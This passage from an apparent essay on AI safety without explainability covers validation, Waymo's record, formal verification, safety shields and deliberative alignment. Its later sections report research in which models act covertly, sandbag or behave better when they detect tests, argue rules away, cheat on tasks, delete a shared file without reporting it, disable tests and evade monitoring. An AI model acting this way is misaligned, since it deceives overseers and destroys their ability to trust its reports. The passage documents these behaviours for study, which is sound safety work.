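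Testing a system before use gives its error rate, but a doctor with one patient wants to know whether the system's answer for that patient is wrong. Patil and Heinrichs think reliability is not enough, because even a very reliable system can make a rare mistake that no person would make. They cite a network that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a few small black and white rectangles on it. For systems too complex to explain, they propose a check called verifiability. A network that looks for a brain disease in a scan would also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor knows but the network has not been given. If it gets those right, the doctor has more reason to trust its prediction about the disease, which nobody can check yet.

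To illustrate the possible benefit with invented numbers, suppose 5% of scans are so badly corrupted that the network can only guess. It gets both age and sex right on 90% of good scans and 10% of corrupted ones. If doctors set aside every scan where it gets either one wrong, they lose 14% of the scans, but only about 0.6% of the rest are corrupted. The check would not catch a network that reads every scan clearly but has learned something false about the disease, as the pneumonia models did about asthma.

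Patil and Heinrichs acknowledge that the method depends on choosing the right extra predictions, and that bad choices could make the network less accurate. They also suggest the reverse check, in which the network should do no better than chance at predicting something that should not influence its answer. They offer all of this as a complement to explanation, and accept that the network stays opaque. An insulin pump could use the same idea by predicting the patient's glucose an hour after each dose. The sensor would show whether the prediction was right, too late for that dose but in time to stop later ones.

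### What a clean record is worth

Statisticians call the earlier estimate the rule of three. A tester needs about 3/p clean trials to support a failure rate of at most p with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean trials in a row, equal to 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3.) A claim of at most one failure in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean trials, drawn from the conditions of use.

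That is sometimes feasible. A pump that doses every five minutes gives about 105,000 doses a year, so a hundred patients would receive 3 million in under four months.

The conditions are strict, however. A single failure in the 3 million trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. Doses given to the same patient on the same afternoon are not independent, so the effective number of trials is smaller than the number of doses. And if the manufacturer updates the software, the clean record applies only to the old version. Engineers may have good reason to think the update changed nothing important, but that reason comes from knowing something about how the system works.

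### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the largest test records of any AI system that can kill people. By its own count, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim of 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 841. The 82% and 841 figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

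With 185 crashes, chance alone would move the count by only about 15% in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap. The comparison with human drivers is more open to dispute, but an independent study reached a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

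By Robbins's envelopment standard, driverless cars should not be on the road, because nobody can list everything they will encounter there. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries than its cars did over the same miles. Envelopment and validation usually appear as parts of one approach, but here they lead to opposite conclusions, and the evidence favours validation.

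On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its taxis still run on city streets. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

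The good average and the ban are compatible, because cars can do well on average over all miles and still handle a rare situation badly. Suppose one mile in 100,000 takes a car past an active freeway closure. The true figure is probably lower, since most of the driving was not on freeways. The 270 million miles would then include 2,700 closures. Even if the cars had handled every one correctly, the rule of three would only support a claim that they fail at no more than one closure in 900.

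The ban shows the main attraction of outside limits. The regulator could stop the cars from entering freeway closures within days, without waiting for an explanation of why they did it. Getting them safely back on the freeway is harder. Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures. Waymo gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, and according to the regulator, its cars kept entering construction zones. The company must now show that its cars can recognise and respond to such zones. It could do this by testing alone, but its engineers would know better what to test if they knew what the cars had misread.

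Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars behind the record may differ from those on the road today. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they have trouble. The record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together.

### Machines with no short list

Robbins's lists are short because each of his acceptable machines does one thing. A general-purpose agent, which can write programs, search the web and send messages for its user, takes in almost any text and can produce almost any text or command, and its function changes with each request. Robbins accepted that his requirements would rule out a machine like this. In 2019 he did not think this mattered, because he considered general AI "not even on the horizon". General-purpose agents are now in everyday use, so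 the main objection to his approach is that it rules them out.

Validation has the same difficulty. The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble real use. A developer can sample last month's requests, but next month's will be different, partly because people give a more capable agent new kinds of work. An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and then no number of failure-free trials would support the claim.

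A company can limit what its agent does without explaining the agent's behaviour by running it on an isolated computer, with no access to bank accounts or the open internet. But software isolation works only if its designers have closed every way out, and an agent that writes programs can look for one they missed. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July. Strong isolation also takes away much of the agent's value. For example, blocking an agent from sending email prevents it from doing harm that way, but also stops it from answering messages.

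Putting an envelope around each use of a model is more promising. Robbins imagines a machine that draws on weather reports, voice commands and any other data it can find, but can only advise its owner whether to wear a jacket. Even a very capable general model could do little harm in that job. Likewise, if a language model ran the insulin pump, the clamp would still cap the dose at 10 units.

This works when every output the envelope allows is tolerable in every situation. An agent that maintains a company's software has no such outputs to choose from, because a command that deletes an old backup on Monday may delete the only good copy on Tuesday. Limits on that agent have to depend on the situation, whether engineers prove in advance that the limits will hold or check each command before it runs.

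## The case for proof, and for models simple enough to be proved safe

To prove in advance that an agent will stay within its limits, engineers need a mathematical description of the agent and of every situation it might meet. Supporters think this is worth the effort because nothing weaker than proof can withstand an intelligent opponent. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the strictest position in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that a clever adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, but cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A system that has passed every test may still have a flaw that the testers missed and that a more capable AI may find.

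They also argue that proof is the only path to safety. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement which is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They are right that a safe system has a proof of its safety. If a pump is safe in every state, a list that checks each state is a proof. But the list may be too long for anyone to write down, so a system may be safe even though nobody has found a proof.

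Dalrymple and colleagues are less strict, since they accept a sound bound on the probability of failure as well as a proof. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to be required to show a similar understanding before release.

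### A specification, a world model and a verifier

The doctor's limit of 10 units applies to the pump's output, but the doctor's main concern is what happens to the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework called guaranteed safe AI for proving claims about outcomes. It has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification under the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. For the pump, the specification might be that glucose stays above 70 for four hours after any dose. The world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change glucose, and the verifier would have to cover every case the equations allow.

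Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
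| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | An automatic search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The clamp comes close to the highest level for world models, because its limit does not depend on how the patient's body works. Most useful specifications do depend on how some part of the world works, and critics doubt that anyone can model this well enough. Nora Ammann, who worked on the framework, responds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

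This kind of caution limits what the pump can do. Suppose its world model predicts that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by somewhere between 20 and 60. (These numbers are invented too.) The verifier has to allow for the worst case, so at a reading of 180 it would approve at most 1.8 units, since 180 − 1.8 × 60 is about 70. A patient whose glucose falls by only 25 per unit could safely have 4 units, so the smaller dose would leave their glucose high. A wider range is more likely to include the true effect, but it restricts the pump more.

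The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof of safety over n steps is in fact safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a pump that doses every five minutes, with ε at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a probability of staying safe of at least 99.7% for a day but only 35% for a year. The true probability could be much higher, because an error in the model may not hurt anyone. Still, the guarantee weakens over time, so it makes sense to prove safety for a short period and then renew the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if the two diverge.

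None of this requires anyone to understand the AI. But people have to understand the specification and the world model, or they cannot tell whether the proof is about the right property and applies to the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues think the world model may often be easier to understand than the AI. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing chess well.

### Passing intervals through a network

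To verify a neural network, engineers need a way to cover infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest way is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the input x can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. This calculation covers every input, and the resulting range is exact because the output reaches both 0 and 1.

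In other cases the range comes out too wide. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if each term lies in [0, 1], the interval method returns [−1, 1]. It subtracts the highest possible value from the lowest, and the lowest from the highest, because it does not track that both terms come from the same x. The bound is sound because it contains the true answer, but it is loose. A verifier that uses sound but loose bounds never passes an unsafe network, but it may fail to pass a safe one.

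This can matter for a pump. Suppose a small network computes

dose = ReLU((glucose − 100)/20) − ReLU((glucose − 300)/20).

The part before the minus sign is the manufacturer's rule from earlier, and the part after it cancels any increase above a reading of 300. The dose never exceeds 10 units, so the doctor's claim is true. However, for readings from 40 to 400, the two parts lie in [0, 15] and [0, 5], so the interval method returns [−5, 15] and cannot confirm the claim.

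Splitting the range helps. From 40 to 300, the part after the minus sign is always 0 and the rest is at most 10, which proves that the dose is at most 10 for those readings. From 300 to 400, the method still returns [5, 15]. Cutting that range into 20 pieces lowers the upper limit to 10.25, but no number of pieces will lower it to 10. A better verifier keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. Above 300, the dose is (glucose − 100)/20 − (glucose − 300)/20, which simplifies to exactly 10.

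Splitting also takes far more computation when there are many inputs. If a controller takes in the past day's 288 readings, cutting the range of each reading in half produces 2²⁸⁸ pieces, a number with 87 digits. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* notes that network verification is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast on every network could be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers have improved quickly on the networks people actually give them. Some of the best, in a family called CROWN, compute provable bounds on the value of every artificial neuron.

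The difficulty of a proof depends on the property to be proved as well as the number of weights. In 2022 the field's annual competition included a photograph classifier with about 138 million weights, but the questions about it concerned small changes to particular photographs, which are much easier to handle than proving something about every photograph. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and the properties people want from them are far harder to state. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro agrees that bounding the outputs in this way is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He would let such a model compute anything, but require a proof with each solution before it can affect the world.

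### Learning with a network, running on code

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a more radical step, keeping neural networks out of most safety-critical systems once the learning is over. They think networks owe their success to how well they learn. A network's error changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can improve it a little at a time, whereas a search through all possible computer programs has no such smooth changes to guide it. They argue that once the network has found a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently.

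They would have AI discover the method, write it as a program and prove that the program meets a specification. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. A language model could write the program directly, or another AI could study the trained network through mechanistic interpretability and translate what it finds into code. As one exercise, they propose training a network to sort lists and then recovering the sorting algorithm from its weights.

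The extracted program is an explanation complete enough to replace the network. If researchers explain a pump's network wrongly and leave the network controlling the pump, patients may get doses that nobody expected. If they replace the network with the extracted program, the doctor's limit holds however badly the program copies the network, because the proof concerns the program. Errors in the copy may still make the pump treat patients worse.

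Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a general mathematical proof checker only 300 lines long. They also expected AI to become much better at finding proofs, and it has. The weaker part of their plan is translating a trained model into readable code. People have verified substantial programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but those programs were written for people to understand. Nobody has turned a capable language model into readable code. There may be no short program that does the same job, and a program of several billion lines would be little easier to verify than the weights.

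### A proof covers only what people wrote down

The hardest part may be defining safety. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. People also disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, so the guarantee would again depend on explanation.

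A developer might also replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute can track harm well in normal use but fail once a system starts to optimise for it. For example, a chatbot might reduce complaints by flattering people. More capable systems need more accurate specifications.

Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture show a pedestrian, but a collision between a car and a person can be defined. A safety proof for the whole system still depends on assumptions about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such assumptions fundamental to the requirements, and say that identifying them is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system.

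The dispute about DNA shows that the choice of specification greatly affects how hard a proof would be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that would verify, for each DNA sequence someone wants to make, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. Critics reply that predicting whether a new virus will make people ill would require simulating a human body in molecular detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

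Ammann would again settle for a cautious approximation. The verifier would compare each protein that a virus carries with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. She accepts that this would rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would also miss some dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin. Omohundro would instead have a biosafety board list the safe sequences, so the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. His version is much more believable, because people make the difficult judgement about biology and the proof covers only the machine.

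Some critics also accuse supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not depend on this, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. That seems a fair account of Dalrymple and colleagues' position, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write as if only certainty were enough.

Hatfield-Dodds raises a harder objection in a comment on Ammann's essay. He complains that supporters talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that proof is feasible, but about today's most powerful AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann largely concedes the point about feasibility. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and above all software, where proofs could make it much harder for a rogue AI or a criminal to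 break into critical systems. Such proofs would be very useful and would make the world safer from general-purpose AI, but they would not show that any general-purpose AI is itself safe.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in the same direction. In early 2024 it began a programme to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs.

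By May 2026 the programme's applications had shifted towards cybersecurity, and Ammann, in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit. The programme is therefore funding ways to reveal hidden assumptions and surprising cases. These methods help explain the proved claim, but the AI itself can remain as opaque as before.

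### Rudin's argument for starting with a readable model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models from the start. She reasoned that if a post-hoc explanation matched a model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that doesn't match on every input is wrong for some of them. For a pump that doses every five minutes, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time would be wrong for about 29 doses a day.

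Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the features already mean something to people. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. The medical studies described earlier suggest that the loss of accuracy varies. The readable pneumonia model lost little or no accuracy, but for patients on ventilators, the opaque network predicted clearly better than a decision tree.

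Her argument works well against explanations that claim to describe everything a model does, but a guarantee can need much less than a full description. For example, "the dose never exceeds 10 units" covers every reading without specifying the dose for any of them. Some researchers are trying to prove statements like this from partial explanations of ordinary networks.

Proofs are much easier for readable models. In a purely additive model, each feature contributes through its own curve, and the output is the sum of the contributions. If the features can vary independently, the largest possible output is the sum of the highest points on the curves. For the controller with 288 readings, each with 361 possible values, a verifier would have to evaluate about 104,000 points instead of every combination of readings.

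This shortcut stops being exact when features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* gives an example in which two terms share a feature that can be 0 or 1. At 0 the terms contribute −2 and 3, and at 1 they contribute 3 and −2, so their sum is always 1. Adding up the lowest value of each term gives −4. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the bound is loose because the calculation treats one shared value as if it were two. Leaving out interactions would avoid the problem, but models with interactions were significantly more accurate than purely additive ones across nine benchmarks. An insulin pump's model needs at least one interaction, because the right dose at a glucose reading of 180 depends on how much insulin is still active from earlier doses.

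### Proofs about decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether glucose is above 150, and each path ends at a leaf with a fixed answer. A person can prove that a tree never gives more than 10 units of insulin just by reading the leaves. Proving what will happen over many decisions in a row is harder, because each decision affects the next input. The tree's structure still helps, because it divides the inputs into a limited number of regions with a known decision in each.

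Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama took advantage of this in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They trained neural networks to play simple games by trial and error, and then trained decision trees to imitate them. A tree trained only on the network's games would have no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to. They therefore let the tree play, recorded what the network would have done in each position, and trained the tree again on the results. They gave more weight to positions where a bad move would do more harm.

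They proved that one tree never loses at a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole stably balanced on a moving cart. For a version of Pong closer to the original, they proved that a tree was robust to small changes in its inputs. The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. As with code extracted from a network, the proofs are about the trees that choose the actions, so they hold even where a tree differs from its network.

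The tree has one disadvantage that the equal scores don't show. In the version of Pong closer to the original, it received a short list of numbers describing the game, such as the position of the ball, while a network can learn to play from the picture on the screen. A tree that tested individual pixels would probably be too large to read or verify, so another system, most likely a neural network, would have to turn the picture into those numbers.

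### Safety shields and their explanations

A safety shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the AI choose among the rest. It works like the clamp on the pump, except that the actions it allows depend on the situation. The network stays in use, so the system keeps most of its abilities.

Engineers usually compute a shield as a table that lists the allowed actions for every state of a simplified world model. The table comes with a guarantee, but it can have hundreds of thousands of entries, and reading it does not show why an action is unsafe. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain the table.

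They begin by calculating the risk of each action. The risk of a state s over the next h steps is the lowest probability of breaking the safety rule that any way of acting can achieve. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In other words, it is the chance of breaking the rule if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold that the user has set. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky.

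The explanations come in three layers of trees. The first tree sorts states into four categories: safe, where every action is allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action is too risky; and unsafe, where the agent has already broken the rule. For critical and dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If a user wants to know why the shield blocked an action, a third tree shows what could happen next.

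In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The top tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The next tree shows that the car has to brake because the distance is under 5 metres. The last tree shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there it will hit the obstacle within two steps even if it brakes.

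Rieder and colleagues tested the method on simulated highway driving, on an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, and on a grid of slippery ice with holes. The highway and taxiway results show how much smaller the trees are than the shields:

| Simulation | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the top tree | Average nodes in a second-layer tree |
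|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiway, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The layers help most in the largest case, where a user would read a tree of 57 nodes, and perhaps another of about 45, instead of one of 555. When the speed is fixed, a single tree would do almost as well. The trees stay small partly because people can supply useful quantities to branch on, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the explanations were by counting nodes, and did not test them on people.

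These explanations avoid Rudin's objection because the top tree puts every state in the world model into the correct category. The tree can match the shield exactly and still be useful because it is much smaller. But the trees explain only the shield, so if the shield allows both braking and changing lanes, they do not show why the network chose to change lanes.

The guarantee comes from the shield and would hold without the trees, but the trees can help a person notice a bad specification. On the highway, the shield enforces a gap of 20 metres at speeds of up to 29 metres per second, at which a car covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds. A driver who saw that number would probably ask for a longer gap, though the proof is correct for the gap the researchers chose.

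The threshold, which was 0.075 in the ice simulation, limits the risk of each action and not of the whole journey. An agent that took 20 allowed steps, each with a 5% chance of ending in a hole and no other risk, would have about a 64% chance of falling in. The highway and taxiway simulations avoid this problem by setting the threshold to zero. The shield then allows no risk as long as the agent starts from a state with a safe way out, though this guarantee still depends on the world model.

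World models also grow quickly. Going from two lanes at a fixed speed to three lanes at variable speeds increased the shield about 650-fold, from 358 entries to 232,216. On a real road, the shield would also need the positions of other cars, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a guard is difficult to build without relying on AI to perceive the surroundings. If the AI misses a car, the shield will approve actions that are safe only if that car isn't there. An agent that writes software or answers email poses a more basic problem, because nobody has a list of the states it can be in.

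## The case for making a system justify an action before it acts

People can examine the action an agent is about to take even if nobody can list the states it might reach. Some researchers therefore propose making an AI system give its reasons before each action, and stopping any action whose reasons are not good enough. If a language model ran the insulin pump, it might write "the reading is 320 and the doctor allows up to 10 units, so the dose is 9" before the motor moved. Unlike "because glucose is 320", this justifies the dose, and a reader can check it against the doctor's limit.

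Supporters disagree about what should judge the reasons. Some train the model to work through written rules and decide whether an action is allowed. Others leave the decision to a separate program, which compares the system's claims with facts from other sources.

### Teaching a model to reason from written rules

Developers used to teach language models safe behaviour mainly by example. They wrote rules about harmful requests, but used them only to decide which of a model's answers were good. The model learned from those verdicts without ever seeing the rules, so it had to work out for itself what they were. In December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a method that teaches a model the text of the rules and how to reason from them. As OpenAI explained in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the training goes like this:

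1. The developers train a model to reason and to be helpful, without any data about safety.
2. They give it prompts that raise safety questions, with the relevant rules placed ahead of each one. The model refers to the rules in its chain of thought before it answers.
3. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results. The developers keep the good ones and delete the rules from the prompts.
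4. They train the first model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. Because the rules are no longer in the prompts, it has to learn what they say as well as how to apply them.
5. They finish with reinforcement learning, in which the second model rewards answers that follow the rules.

Nobody has to write example answers by hand. In OpenAI's main illustration, a user sends a message in a simple code, asking how to make a payment that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the message, writes in its chain of thought that the user wants help avoiding the police, checks this against the policy and refuses.

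OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, improved on tests of both refusing harmful requests that users had disguised and answering harmless requests that sounded harmful. Improving on both matters because a model can easily do well on the first test by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything.

Requiring a model to justify an action before it acts makes it more likely to think of the right rule at the right moment. But nothing outside the model forces its action to follow from its justification. Since it can state a rule correctly and then break it, any guarantee about its behaviour has to be statistical.

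### Tests for covert actions

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried the method on a harder problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a measurable stand-in for scheming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a short set of rules against covert action and deception. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that were unlike the training and included more than 180 environments.

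In tests that researchers had designed to bring out covert behaviour, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

However, the models often remarked in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

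Suppose, for illustration, that a model acts covertly in 4% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will act covertly in only 0.4% of them, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 4%.

### Arguing a rule away

A model that reasons from rules can also find reasons not to follow them. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology. The reasoner already has an outcome in mind, so it emphasises the reasons for it and downplays the reasons against it.

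Researchers used rewards to train a small language model to behave one way, then gave it written principles that asked for the opposite. In one case they rewarded it for answering harmful requests, then told it to avoid harm. In others they rewarded it for recommending immediate payoffs, then told it to recommend delayed ones, or the other way round. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and its reasoning became more strained. In one chain of thought, it concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

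The same thing happened with choices that had nothing to do with safety. Models trained to prefer either low-risk or high-risk options found reasons to recommend the kind they were trained to prefer when their principles called for the other.

Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can be perfectly faithful. The reasoning may explain accurately how the model reached its answer but be worthless as a justification. It can also persuade a small model assigned to check the reasoning for violations.

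In these experiments the model saw the principles only after training. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules during training, which might make them harder to argue away. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. They included the last two because the original model has no such preferences, which makes it easy to see whether the training worked. They then trained the model on documents about the rules, on examples of reasoning from them, and with rewards for following them. To make the examples, they showed the model the constitution while it answered, then deleted the constitution before training, as OpenAI had done.

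After training, the models almost always picked the listed cheeses and the American companies, and they gave fewer harmful answers than the original model. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was written as a maths problem.

The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of this training. The models that had learned the constitution reached only 60% in the same number of steps, but by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original's. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Reminding the models of the constitution afterwards did not restore their refusals.

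The models differed most clearly in their reasoning. Those that had learned the constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model, which often gave no justification. One model decided that a request about a shiv, a homemade knife, was acceptable because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit card details, reasoned that nobody would be physically hurt. The models trained on the constitution had learned to consult the rules, and the later training taught them to find exceptions.

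An insulin pump could go wrong in the same way. If the developers rewarded its model for keeping glucose low, the model might learn to write that the 10-unit limit applies only to single doses, and then give 8 units twice in ten minutes.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether it helps to teach a model the reasons for its rules. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and one derived the rules from America's interests. The choice of version made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers or argued the rule away. Earlier studies had found that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to reinterpret them, and Khursheed and colleagues accept that their result may depend on the constitutions they chose. They also trained only one model on each constitution.

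The experiment was deliberately artificial. Half of the prompts in the later training took the form that the researchers rewarded, and they used one fairly small model. Some of the good behaviour also survived. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models that had learned the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on text tasks unlike those in training. Khursheed and colleagues note that the training against covert actions lost only a little of its effect when OpenAI's models were trained further, and suggest this may be because the further training did not reward covert behaviour.

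Reasoning from rules seems to survive ordinary training fairly well, but not training that rewards the model for breaking the rules. Developers can easily create such rewards by accident. For example, if the automatic tests in a programming exercise have a fault, a model earns the same reward for exploiting the fault as for writing a correct program.

### Cheating by models that can give reasons

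Every leading model can now produce a fluent justification for almost anything, but the models differ enormously in how often they break the rules. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models, and their cheating rates, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

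This compares finished models that differ in their training data, their rewards and much else, and is not an experiment on explanation. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment and made the model with the lowest rate, but the comparison cannot show whether the method led to the low rate. It does show that being able to give reasons is not enough to keep an agent honest.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a simpler measure, putting a rule in the prompt. It gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the task legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the mildest instructions to 8.5% under the strictest. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and eight still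 passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. A written rule can change what models do, but this one fell far short of keeping them within a limit.

Thinking about a rule also does not reliably stop a model from breaking it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that every model it examined on its own cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, but sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. If AISI had made them justify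 each action in advance, they would probably have said that many of these actions were allowed.

The same thing happens outside evaluations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

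### Treating the reasons as claims to check

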